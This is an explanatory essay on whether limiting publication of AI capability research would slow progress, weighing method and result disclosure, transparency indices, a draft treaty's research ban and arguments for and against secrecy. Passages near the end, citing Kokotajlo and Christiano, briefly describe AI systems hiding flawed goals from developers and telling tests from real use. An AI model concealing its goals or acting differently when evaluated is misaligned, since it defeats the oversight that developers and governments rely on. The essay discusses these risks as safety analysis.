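# Restricting the publication of AI capability research: could it slow progress, and what would it mean for companies?

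## What AI companies publish and what a restriction would cover

AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, publish research papers, technical reports on new models, test scores and announcements. Some also give away code or finished models. Rivals read what they publish. They can learn how to get a result from a paper, and even from a bare announcement they learn that the result is within reach.

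Some people want companies to publish less of their capability research, meaning work that makes AI systems able to do more, or do the same with less computing power or data. They expect this to slow AI progress and ease competition between developers. Critics answer that it would change little, or that it would mostly keep information from outsiders, including researchers who work on making AI safe. Publication includes at least four activities, though both camps tend to discuss it as one, and a rule that stops one of them can leave the others unaffected.

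### Four things a company can release

A modern language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The company picks an architecture (the layout of the function), collects text, and runs a training process that adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. More training then turns the raw model into something people can use. The company can describe each step publicly or keep it secret.

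Method disclosure means publishing how a result was produced, including the architecture, training recipe, settings and data. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this in March 2022 with a paper on a model called Chinchilla. Its researchers had trained more than 400 models to work out how a developer should divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text, and they published the answer. DeepMind did not release Chinchilla's weights or sell access to it. The paper also reported results, since researchers show that a method works by showing what it achieved. Method disclosure therefore hardly ever happens without results, though a patent application probably comes closest.

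In result disclosure, a company reveals that a system can do something but not how it was built. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It published the model's proofs but not the training recipe, and customers could not use the model. Publishing a chart of scores is also result disclosure. An example is OpenAI's November 2026 record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its raw models predict unseen text.

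A company can also release code, datasets or trained weights. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2025) points out that Meta offered the weights of its Llama 4 models for download in 2025 but issued no technical report for them. Weights reveal part of the method, because nobody can run a model without knowing its architecture, but they do not contain the training data or the training recipe.

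Deployment, finally, means giving customers or the public access to a model. Midjourney sells access to a popular image generator, but according to Stanford HAI it shares no information about the data behind its models, their risks, or what it does to reduce them. Rivals can still learn from a deployed model by trying it to see what is possible, and they can attempt distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs.

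### From open papers to closed reports

AI companies took the custom of publishing their methods from universities, and for some years the largest companies followed it closely. The best-known example is *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by eight researchers, most of them at Google, that introduced the transformer, the architecture used in almost every large language model since. The paper gave the number of layers, the training schedule, the public translation datasets and the larger model's training time (three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips), and it linked to code. This was enough detail for a competent team elsewhere to rebuild the system, and many teams did.

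OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), its layer counts and the mixture of its training text, but the company kept the weights and sold access instead. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed less about methods. It has many pages of exam results, including a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam and 86.4% on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, up from 70% for the company's previous model. On how the model was built, it says only that GPT-4 is a transformer, trained on public and licensed data and then refined using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also said it planned to share further technical details with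 third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those reasons against the scientific value of openness.

One passage of that report shows how hard it can be to separate method from result. Before GPT-4's training run finished, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss, which measures its error in predicting text. It fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to small models trained in the same way. L is the loss, C is the computing used in training, a and b are constants that fit the small runs, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing was used. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and the forecast was accurate. That is valuable to a rival deciding whether to spend a fortune on one very large run, because it means small tests can predict the outcome. But OpenAI drew the chart with GPT-4's computing set to 1, so readers couldn't tell from it how much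 GPT-4 had used.

Conference records show a similar but less sharp turn at about the same time. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020 and has since fallen by 14%. That is presumably a relative fall, which would leave the share near 10%. Other researchers cited the industry-funded papers more over the same years.

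Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check whether 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 had an industry author and whether they documented seven things another team would want for repeating the work, such as code, data and experimental settings. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. They describe this as fewer industry papers, but their chart shows shares. The five conferences together grew tenfold over the decade, so the number of industry papers may not have fallen.

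In the same study, the share of papers that provided both code and data rose from 11% to 64%. Over the whole period, industry and academic papers did not differ significantly in how many of the seven items they documented, but from 2018 industry papers tended to document more, reversing the earlier pattern. Coakley and colleagues suggest this may be because the work companies still send to conferences is essentially academic or no longer gives them an edge. If so, the field as a whole became more open while companies stopped publishing the work closest to the best products. The study cannot confirm this, because it covers only published papers and counts any paper with at least one company author as "industry".

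### Where disclosure stands in 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Industry alone produced 87 of them. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code and only four with code under an open-source licence. In 2020 these two groups were about equal in number. The most common form of release, used for 45 of the models, was access through an API, a paid connection that lets customers send requests to a model without having a copy of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

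Epoch AI chooses its notable models by hand and keeps adding to the list, so the counts change. The same chapter gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while the web summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives 59 and 35. A change of that size would not reverse an 80-to-4 split.

Even when a company withholds details, outsiders can estimate how much computing went into a model from the hardware and how long it ran, or more roughly from the model's test scores. They have no equally good way to estimate its size. Stanford HAI's chart of reported parameter counts has stayed flat near one trillion for three years, probably because the companies with the largest models stopped reporting them.

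The other measure people often cite is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 40 points across 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI each scored 14. Five of the biggest American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle.

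The fall from 58 to 40 is weaker evidence than it looks. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to meet, according to the project page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Four companies were also new to the index, and all four scored in the bottom half. Cases where a company stopped disclosing specific information are more convincing, because changes to the index can't produce them. Meta's missing Llama 4 report is one example. Wan and colleagues note another: AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the top three.

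The index is also a poor measure of how much a company's disclosures would help competitors. Only 34 of its 100 indicators concern what went into building a model, and some of those cover matters like pay for data workers or carbon emissions. Much of the rest covers risks, usage rules and effects on society. A company could do well on most of the indicators without helping a competitor build anything, and one that explained its training in detail could still score badly.

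DeepSeek comes close to that last case. Its December 2024 report on its V3 model gives the architecture, the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments) and the chip-hours used, and anyone can download the weights. Yet DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues call three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30 points.

Chinese companies now generally release far more model weights than their American competitors. In the September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on a composite of capability tests were closed and the next four were open. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Mozilla also checked 16 notable open releases from around the world, and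 none was fully open, because none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. China also leads in the number of AI publications and in citations, according to Stanford HAI, but those totals include universities and are weak evidence of what its companies disclose.

A restriction adopted today would apply to a field in which the leading American companies already keep most of their methods to themselves. Much of the research still being published comes from developers in another country, from universities, or from company researchers whose work is not closely tied to the main product.

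### Kinds of restriction

Proposals differ a great deal in how much force they involve. From weakest to strongest:

1. A company's own policy. This needs nobody's consent, and it already exists: OpenAI's decision about GPT-4 was one, and Google DeepMind's embargo on some papers, a fixed delay before they appear, is another. The company can drop the policy whenever it likes, and no competitor has to follow. Outsiders also cannot easily tell restraint for safety's sake from ordinary trade secrecy, and OpenAI offered both reasons in a single sentence.

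2. An agreement among companies. Several frontier companies, those training models at or near the highest level of ability, would promise each other to withhold or delay certain kinds of work. They would have to settle which work counts and find some way of noticing a breach. The promise would bind only those who made it, so if DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed out, their reports and weights would keep coming.

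3. Government review before publication. Officials would see a paper or a model release in advance and could clear it, delay it or stop it. Companies could no longer simply opt out, but the state would need staff able to judge which findings matter, and quickly enough that routine work did not pile up.

4. A legal ban on the research itself. Here the law would forbid certain work whether or not anyone meant to publish it. The other three restrictions all leave a company free to go on improving its models in private.

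Any of the first three could apply to some kinds of release and not others. For example, a government might restrict weights but not papers. Mozilla's chief technology officer, introducing the September report on open models, wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" in the preceding weeks.

Methods would be the easiest to restrict, since a company loses little by keeping them secret and may gain from it. Results are harder to restrict because a company that sells a model has to tell customers what it does, and anyone can test the model once it is on sale. A rule against announcing results would therefore mainly affect systems that nobody outside the company can use yet, like OpenAI's mathematics model in the summer of 2025. A restriction would also have to allow disclosures meant for oversight, or it would conflict with laws in California and the European Union that require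 companies to disclose information about the risks of frontier AI.

### What "slowing progress" could mean

People who say that less publication would slow AI progress may have quite different outcomes in mind.

Slowing progress may mean slowing the leading company, so that the world's most capable system arrives later. The company's own secrecy would not slow it directly, because it would still have its own findings. If everyone stopped publishing, that might slow the company indirectly, because leading companies also use other groups' research. OpenAI, for example, built GPT-4 on an architecture that Google's researchers had published six years earlier.

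Slowing progress can also mean slowing the developers behind the leader. Withholding methods affects them most directly, because they have to rediscover what the leader knows, buy it, or hire people who know it. The best system would then arrive at about the same time, but others would take longer to match it. Whether that is good depends on who the leader is and what it does with the extra time.

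The remaining possibility is that a restriction leaves fewer competitors, because some companies and investors stay out or give up when they do not know what works or do not realise how much is attainable. For them, news that a result has been achieved can matter as much as the method behind it. The field is already narrow by some measures. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. A policy could reduce the number of developers further without delaying the leading one. Someone worried about races between many developers might still count that as a success, but someone worried about how soon very powerful systems arrive would not.

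## Why published results may draw in more rivals than deployment does

The case for restriction rests on the claim that a company intensifies competition more by publishing research than by selling a product. Proponents think many investors and research managers stay out of AI because they don't know which research directions are worth pursuing, and that they can learn this from published results. Published methods then save them the work of figuring out how to achieve those results. Each new competitor is also one more party to persuade if developers later try to agree to slow down.

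### From a published result to a new competitor

Suppose a company is deciding whether to try a new way of training models. Roughly, it goes ahead if

pV > C

where p is the chance that the method works, V is what success would be worth, and C is the cost of getting there. A published result raises p, because somebody has already succeeded. Take V as $1 billion and C as $200 million, both invented figures. If the managers put p at 0.1, the expected gain is $100 million and they stay out. If a rival's announcement moves them to 0.5, the expected gain is $500 million and they go ahead, although they have learned nothing about how the rival did it.

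The usual examples are two OpenAI papers from 2020. One, on scaling laws, showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the developer adds parameters, text and computing power. That made a large training run look less risky to managers. The other described GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than OpenAI's previous model and much more capable. Critics who worry about AI safety say the two papers gave many other groups a reason to build similar models and showed investors new ways to make money. They accept that others would have found the same things eventually, but object that OpenAI made it happen sooner.

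Published methods affect C. If a developer has k plausible recipes, each costs c to test and only one works, it will run (k + 1)/2 tests on average before finding the right one. A developer that has read the recipe needs only one test. For example, DeepMind's researchers trained about 400 models for the Chinchilla paper and found that a model should get about 20 tokens of text per parameter, where GPT-3 had received fewer than two. Any reader could use that ratio without repeating the experiments. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review of how AI companies should handle risky findings, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest that the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of developers able to build powerful language models, though they do not count them.

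News of a rival's success can also lower V, because a company that arrives late may expect a smaller share of the market. People who hold this view assume that the prize in AI is too large for this to deter many people. When Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2023, Microsoft had recently put $10 billion into OpenAI and Google $300 million into Anthropic, and new research groups were appearing every few months. Companies also publish partly because it helps them attract investors and talented researchers, according to the review. A paper that helps OpenAI raise money may also lead other investors to back its competitor.

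Having more competitors then makes restraint harder to arrange. Wasil and colleagues imagine 20 leading developers, all within three months of the frontier. Each would feel pressure to cut back on safety work, and the least careful would have a fair chance of coming first. An agreement among three companies also requires trust between only 3 pairs, while one among 20 requires it between 190. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping a promise to slow down, all three would keep it 86% of the time, but all 20 would do so only 36% of the time. Real companies watch one another, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

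### Why a product might matter less

A customer pays for useful answers and doesn't need to know how the company trained the model. The company can sell a model weaker than its best and limit what each customer does with it. A rival that wants to learn from the product has to probe it, and will mainly see what the company tuned it to do. In principle, a company could earn money from AI without telling the rest of the field which line of research had worked. Some people who want the tightest limits on research would still allow today's products to be sold.

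ChatGPT is a difficult case for this argument. OpenAI released it in November 2022 without a research paper, yet Wasil and colleagues list it with GPT-3 and Chinchilla among the releases that affected the whole field, because it appears to have increased hype and the pace of work. Defenders of the argument can reply that earlier papers had already described how to build something similar, so the product drew people towards methods that were already public. They can also point to Adept and Generally Intelligent, two start-ups aiming at human-level AI that began before ChatGPT came out. But OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, so the start-ups' dates cannot separate the effect of papers from the effect of deployed products.

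A popular product such as ChatGPT shows people what is worth pursuing, as a paper does, and probably reaches more investors. The better argument that publication draws in more rivals is that a paper can reveal methods that a product mostly hides, although distillation lets a rival recover some of what the model can do.

People who hold this view have a stronger case when they say that limits on deployment alone would not be enough. A company barred from selling a model could still train it, use it internally and announce its results. The ban might even make announcements more valuable, since a company with nothing new to sell would have few other ways to impress investors.

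### Results without products in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The problem asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can. The proof came from a system that customers could not use. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that the model behind it was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI already sold, and that about 10,000 agents worked in parallel.

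Later in September, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* told investors and rivals about a result before there was a proof to read. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of further results at once, while it was still preparing to release the model that had produced them. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reports 722 papers, and Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports 706 significant results.

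Rivals learned from these announcements that a language model could reach this level, which many informed people had doubted. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another of the prize problems would be solved by the end of the year. Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude model. Announcements like these raise p.

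OpenAI also published figures on effort. Its agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. They produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. For the October results, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average cost equal to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI also released statistics on how many problems it had attempted, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

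None of this showed rivals how to build the model. The figures describe the cost of running it, but not its size, its training data or the cause of the "step change in performance" that OpenAI reported. Outsiders could train on the published proofs, but they could not send the model questions and train on its answers.

The most useful evidence for restricting publication is how the Navier–Stokes project began. OpenAI wrote that on 1 September it heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. The rumours and its new model's performance inspired it to set the model to work on all the prize problems still open. It later realised that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had been working on related problems for almost a year. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method after hearing of their progress. Howlett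 (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI denied this and that its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used none of the pair's prompts, models or proofs. Howlett adds that the two sides' approaches to Navier–Stokes were similar, and that two other mathematicians had originally developed the technique.

Even by OpenAI's own account, a rumour that described no method helped persuade a frontier company to commit millions of dollars' worth of computing within days. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can now be enough to make someone set AI agents looking for it. As agents make searching cheaper, knowing that there is something to find becomes a larger part of what a competitor needs.

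However, the episode is an imperfect fit for the case for restricting publication. OpenAI was already a leading developer, so the rumour brought in no new competitor. The race was to prove a theorem, which is only indirectly a race to build better AI. And neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge had published anything when OpenAI began, so a ban on publication would not have stopped the rumour.

Formal publication also matters less for getting attention than it used to. In July, Alpöge announced on social media a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem, which he had found with Claude. In *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, Hammersley (2026) reports that the post had drawn over 39 million views by the 27th, and observes that staff at AI companies have an advantage because they can use models that are not yet fully public. A restriction that covered journals and technical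 reports but not posts by employees would miss much of what investors see.

### Who has argued for publishing less

Some of the support has come from inside the companies. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested in an interview that *TIME* published in January 2023 that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end. He compared some AI researchers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. According to Wasil and colleagues, Anthropic said the same year that it rarely published its capability work because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

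In 2026 Anthropic follows part of that statement by keeping most of its methods private. Alpöge's announcements, however, made results public. They concerned mathematics, so a rule about AI research would not necessarily cover them, but everyone learned from them what Claude could do. According to the argument for restriction, that knowledge is what attracts competitors. Keeping methods secret also suits a company that sells AI, so the secrecy alone is weak evidence that Anthropic still follows its 2023 reasoning.

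In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts describes limiting publication as one of many possible ways to slow AI. She suggests that companies could release less research that helps other developers. She also suggests that a journal could check a finding, announce only that it had accepted one, and keep a dated record so that the researchers could claim credit later. This would address an obstacle to publishing less, since researchers publish partly to show that they were first. How well it worked would depend on how little the announcement revealed. If readers could guess the subject from the researchers' names, they would still have the hint that OpenAI acted on in September.

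Tamsin Leake, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), has made a much broader appeal for people to stop publishing nearly all ideas and research about AI, including most work meant to make it safer. Leake argues that alignment researchers have to succeed before others build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and so judges a publication by which side it helps more. Since many more people work on capabilities, with much more money, Leake expects almost any insight to help capabilities more than alignment. For example, developers can use findings from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to make the model better. Leake would share this work only with trusted alignment researchers or not share it at all.

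Leake argues that drawing attention to an idea that is already public still spreads it, because some public ideas are better known than others. Even small effects matter, in this view, because they add up to the total risk.

Other alignment researchers reply that Leake overrates ideas. They say useful ones are rare, and the field already has far more suggestions than anyone can test. Capability researchers don't know which suggestions work, and they tend to ignore a proposal until someone they respect backs it or shows strong experimental results. This is a good objection to silencing people who only discuss AI, but it strengthens the narrower case for restricting what frontier companies publish, because those companies can afford the large experiments that settle which ideas are correct. When a frontier company reports that a new training method worked, its rivals can set aside most of the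 alternatives, whereas an outsider's essay proposing the method only gives them another idea to test.

### Why a limit on computing power might need a limit on research

The most detailed proposal that covers publication is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and could do smaller ones freely. Many current models exceed the ban's threshold, including DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

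A limit of this kind holds back only one source of progress, because developers also find better algorithms, which get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues, citing 2024 estimates by Ho and colleagues, put the historical saving at a factor of three each year. If that continued, the saving would reach a factor of four after about 15 months, and a developer could then equal R1 without breaking the ban. After roughly five and a half years the saving would reach a factor of 400, and the same model would fit below 10^22, where nobody needs permission. By the draft's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do a run of that size in about a week. Together, those chips cost around $500,000 in 2025.

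Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimates, the transformer, which Google's researchers published in a paper, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to close to two years of ordinary progress. A steady threefold improvement would at least give governments time to lower the limits, but a jump might give them very little warning. Scher and colleagues also worry that some approach quite unlike today's would need far less computing from the start.

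The threefold figure comes from years in which developers could run ever larger experiments. Some advances show a benefit only at large scale, and a cap would make those harder to find, so algorithmic progress would probably slow somewhat under the treaty even if research stayed legal. But the treaty might need to last for decades, and progress would have to slow a great deal for the limits to stay safe that long.

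Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research. It covers training methods that would greatly increase the ability of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing needed, ways of training models outside monitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general ability. An international body would divide the restricted work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which they would have to prevent. Governments would also have to avoid supporting prohibited research through funding, teaching or publication.

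In the earlier list of restrictions, this counts as a legal ban on research, and it includes a ban on publishing. Deployment would be restricted much less. Companies could keep running existing models in monitored data centres, because Scher and colleagues think the main danger comes from creating more capable ones. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary to prevent superintelligence. Checking that researchers complied would be a large task.

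In their notes on the article, they suggest that governments could start by restricting publication and funding in their own countries. They reason that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so making this kind of work professionally unacceptable would have a large effect. Publication and funding are also practical places to start because officials can see papers and grants more easily than experiments inside a company.

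But a government that restricted only publication would mostly affect universities and the companies that still share their methods. The leading American companies already keep most of their methods private and fund their own research, so they could continue much as before. The draft's case for limiting research supports the full set of restrictions much more than it supports a publication rule alone.

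### If someone else would find it anyway

The most common objection to all these proposals is that withholding an idea is pointless because somebody else will discover it. Supporters mostly accept that somebody will, but they want the delay because it gives alignment researchers more time to work and governments more time to reach an agreement. Grace thinks people wrongly treat temporary delays as worthless. If a company withheld an advance as large as the transformer and others took two years to find it, researchers and governments would have two more years.

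She also doubts that economic pressure makes technologies arrive on schedule. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The example supports her point about inevitability, but it weakens the claim that published results draw in rivals, because Fleming published his finding in 1929 and it attracted very little effort for a decade. A published result draws people in when they have the money and the means to follow it up, as AI companies do now.

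It is less clear how much time secrecy would gain, and its supporters disagree. Wasil and colleagues expect stricter publication policies to have only a small effect on when human-level AI arrives. They see a larger benefit in limiting how many developers know how to build it, which would give the leaders a longer lead and let them use more of it for safety work. They acknowledge that this helps only if the leaders are responsible. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Under secrecy, American companies would keep developing AI, so that estimate doesn't apply directly, but it does suggest that the closest competitors are near enough to discover many things for themselves.

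Wasil and colleagues add an argument for caution that doesn't depend on the length of the delay. A company cannot undo publication, so when nobody knows how dangerous a finding is, the company has reason to wait and decide later whether to publish. However, the wait ends as soon as another developer publishes the same finding.

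## Why secrecy may do more harm than the delay is worth

Opponents of restriction answer that secrecy also does harm, because AI keeps improving while governments, the public and safety researchers know less about it. They disagree about what companies should disclose. Some defend only the publication of results, some want outsiders to test unreleased models, and a few think companies should publish their methods.

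### Knowing what models can do

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that information about what AI systems can and cannot do lowers risk, even if it brings more investment into the field. He had helped start ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models for dangerous abilities. The group was testing agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task in steps with tools such as a web browser. Its report on agents built from GPT-4 and Claude left out the transcripts and most details of the agents. Christiano thought the group should eventually share much more, including its test tasks, its results, and accounts of what the agents did well and badly. He would also share small improvements in agent design when testers could not explain a result without revealing them.

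Christiano argued that a developer that underestimates its model will guard it too weakly, because the right amount of security depends on how much harm a thief could do. Even a cautious developer can wrongly assume, for example, that a model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments also need clear evidence of dangerous abilities before they act. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

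He accepted that rivals would learn something. Investors who had underestimated the models would spend more, and researchers could use a list of weaknesses to decide what to fix. But his "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harms. People who work with language models every day already have a fair idea of what they can do, so published tests mostly inform everyone else. The developers who most want to build bigger models were already short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would speed them up only a little. He also doubted that useful ideas depended much on publication. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently found that a model does better when it writes out its reasoning.

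Christiano had another reason for tolerating extra investment in agents, which is that some of the lost time might come back. In 2023 developers were spending billions of dollars on larger models and far less on agents. If cheap improvements to agents went undiscovered, developers might later find many of them at once, and AI's abilities would jump. Finding them early would leave fewer for later. Suppose better agents bring AI forward by one day, a fraction r of that day comes back later, and a later day is worth v times as much for safety as a day now. The net effect, in present days, is

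rv − 1

Christiano guessed that r was about 0.5. He put v at about 2 for safety research, and possibly higher, because researchers would by then have dangerous systems to study. With r at 0.5 and v at 2, the gain and the loss cancel out. He was open to values of r from 0 to 0.9. If v stays at 2, the world would gain 0.8 of a day with r at 0.9 and lose the whole day with r at 0.

The calculation covers only agents, while other capability research may differ. Christiano pointed out that speeding up every part of AI by a day would give back none of that time, and that r should be lowest where investment is already high. Companies now spend heavily on agents, so by his reasoning r is probably smaller today than it was in 2023. The case for publishing test results still holds, because it depends on the value of understanding. One researcher replied that he was much less sure than Christiano about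 speeding up agents but still supported sharing the results, and Christiano agreed that either reason would be enough.

Christiano thought agents were a fairly safe way to build powerful AI because people could read their steps. One critic expected developers to train agents directly on long, complicated tasks by rewarding success, after which the steps might no longer show what the system was doing. Companies have since done a great deal of this training, which weakens the case for sharing agent designs, although their models still write out much of their reasoning. The critic still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

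Another researcher worried that companies would compete for the best score on a dangerous-capability test. He suggested publishing only the highest score on each task across all the models tested, which would show governments how far the technology had come without ranking the companies. Someone else asked what testers should do if their own work greatly improved agents. Christiano's argument for sharing small improvements would not cover a capability discovery that large.

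Some sceptics doubt that the information would do much good, because nobody has a workable plan for handling dangerous abilities once they arrive. If governments and companies carry on as before, publication mainly helps rivals. Christiano's estimate depends on people responding to what they learn, but he gave no measurement of how often they do.

He defends disclosing results, along with some detail about agent design where testers can't avoid revealing it. One reader concluded that people could share test results and ways of prompting a model, but should keep quiet about techniques for training the underlying model. A frontier company could follow that rule and still keep its most valuable research secret.

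### Training advanced AI in secret

Secrecy may matter more when the hidden system is far ahead of anything on sale. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025), by a former OpenAI researcher, considers a company that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo guessed in April 2025 that companies typically had a new ability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected the company that built AGI to keep it secret for longer, for fear of a public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown, and to use it meanwhile to automate its own research.

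Under secrecy, a few dozen employees would have to work out whether an AI system was trustworthy, and a handful of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Officials would hesitate to bring in outside experts, since each one might leak. Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely trust a system that was not aligned. Some faults in a system's goals would lead it to hide them from its developers, and even one fault like that could be catastrophic if the developers had already given the system wide access. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for such faults.

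If the system did turn out to be aligned, the people controlling it would have unprecedented power, which they could use to take over the government. Kokotajlo also imagines a lesser temptation, in which they fear prosecution for risks they took earlier and ask the AI how to avoid it.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race worse. He now believes rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government would find out about a secret project anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wants companies to publish their best internal test scores and their reasons for thinking their systems are safe, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. He would keep the weights private so that terrorists could not get them, and none of his proposals requires a company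 to publish its training recipe.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay objected that American companies probably cannot spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Internal scores would show them which research directions worked and help them raise money, and they might obtain model outputs for distillation. The commenter thought the disagreement might be mainly about how large this speed-up would be.

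A second reader replied that a rule would apply to every company, so what a single company would lose by opening up alone was irrelevant. For safety, this reader argued, the question is whether companies would spend more on it if their American rivals were further behind. The same reader thought that investors and people in the industry basically know what is going on, while the public can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. The first reader remained sympathetic but said that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones. If careful companies also guard their secrets better, a transparency rule might expose more of their information than of the others'.

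The claim that insiders already know what is coming is only partly convincing. They may be able to guess what the next model will do, but in September 2026 a rumour about mathematics was enough to change OpenAI's plans. Rivals can therefore learn something from surprising internal results, which are also the ones the public would most want to hear about.

Outside access carries a different risk: a researcher could misuse the model or collect its answers for a competitor. The participants thought a company could manage this by limiting how much each person used the model and having people check about 0.1% of the transcripts. If 10,000 researchers each held 1,000 conversations, people would have to read 10,000 of the 10 million transcripts. This seems practical for a large company, though someone who collected answers slowly might avoid detection.

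Another commenter doubted that disclosure would spread power, arguing that whoever decides the system's goals has the power, whether or not the public is watching. The commenter added that an announcement might prompt the president to take control. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, but he hopes that more people would be able to criticise them and that a group trying to seize power would find it harder to catch everyone else unprepared.

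### Publishing methods to spread power

Nathan Lambert (2025) also worries about concentrated power in *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*. Lambert builds models at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that tries to make every part of its training process public. He thinks a sudden leap in AI's abilities is unlikely. He fears instead that AI companies will gradually gain economic and cultural power, partly because their products are more personal and engaging than today's recommendation systems. Open training would let thousands of academics without much computing power study the models and give feedback. It would also let more people learn how to build them.

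Unlike Christiano and Kokotajlo, Lambert defends method disclosure. His disagreement with supporters of restriction is partly about values. He sees a danger in fewer developers knowing how to build powerful models, which Wasil and colleagues consider a benefit. Better evidence about how research spreads would not settle this difference. Lambert also says his position fits well with technological acceleration, so he has less reason than Wasil and colleagues to regard a delay as a gain.

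It is unclear how much published methods would spread power, because the company with the most chips can use them too. The popularity of Chinese open models suggests that released weights have given customers more choice, but training a frontier model still requires money and hardware.

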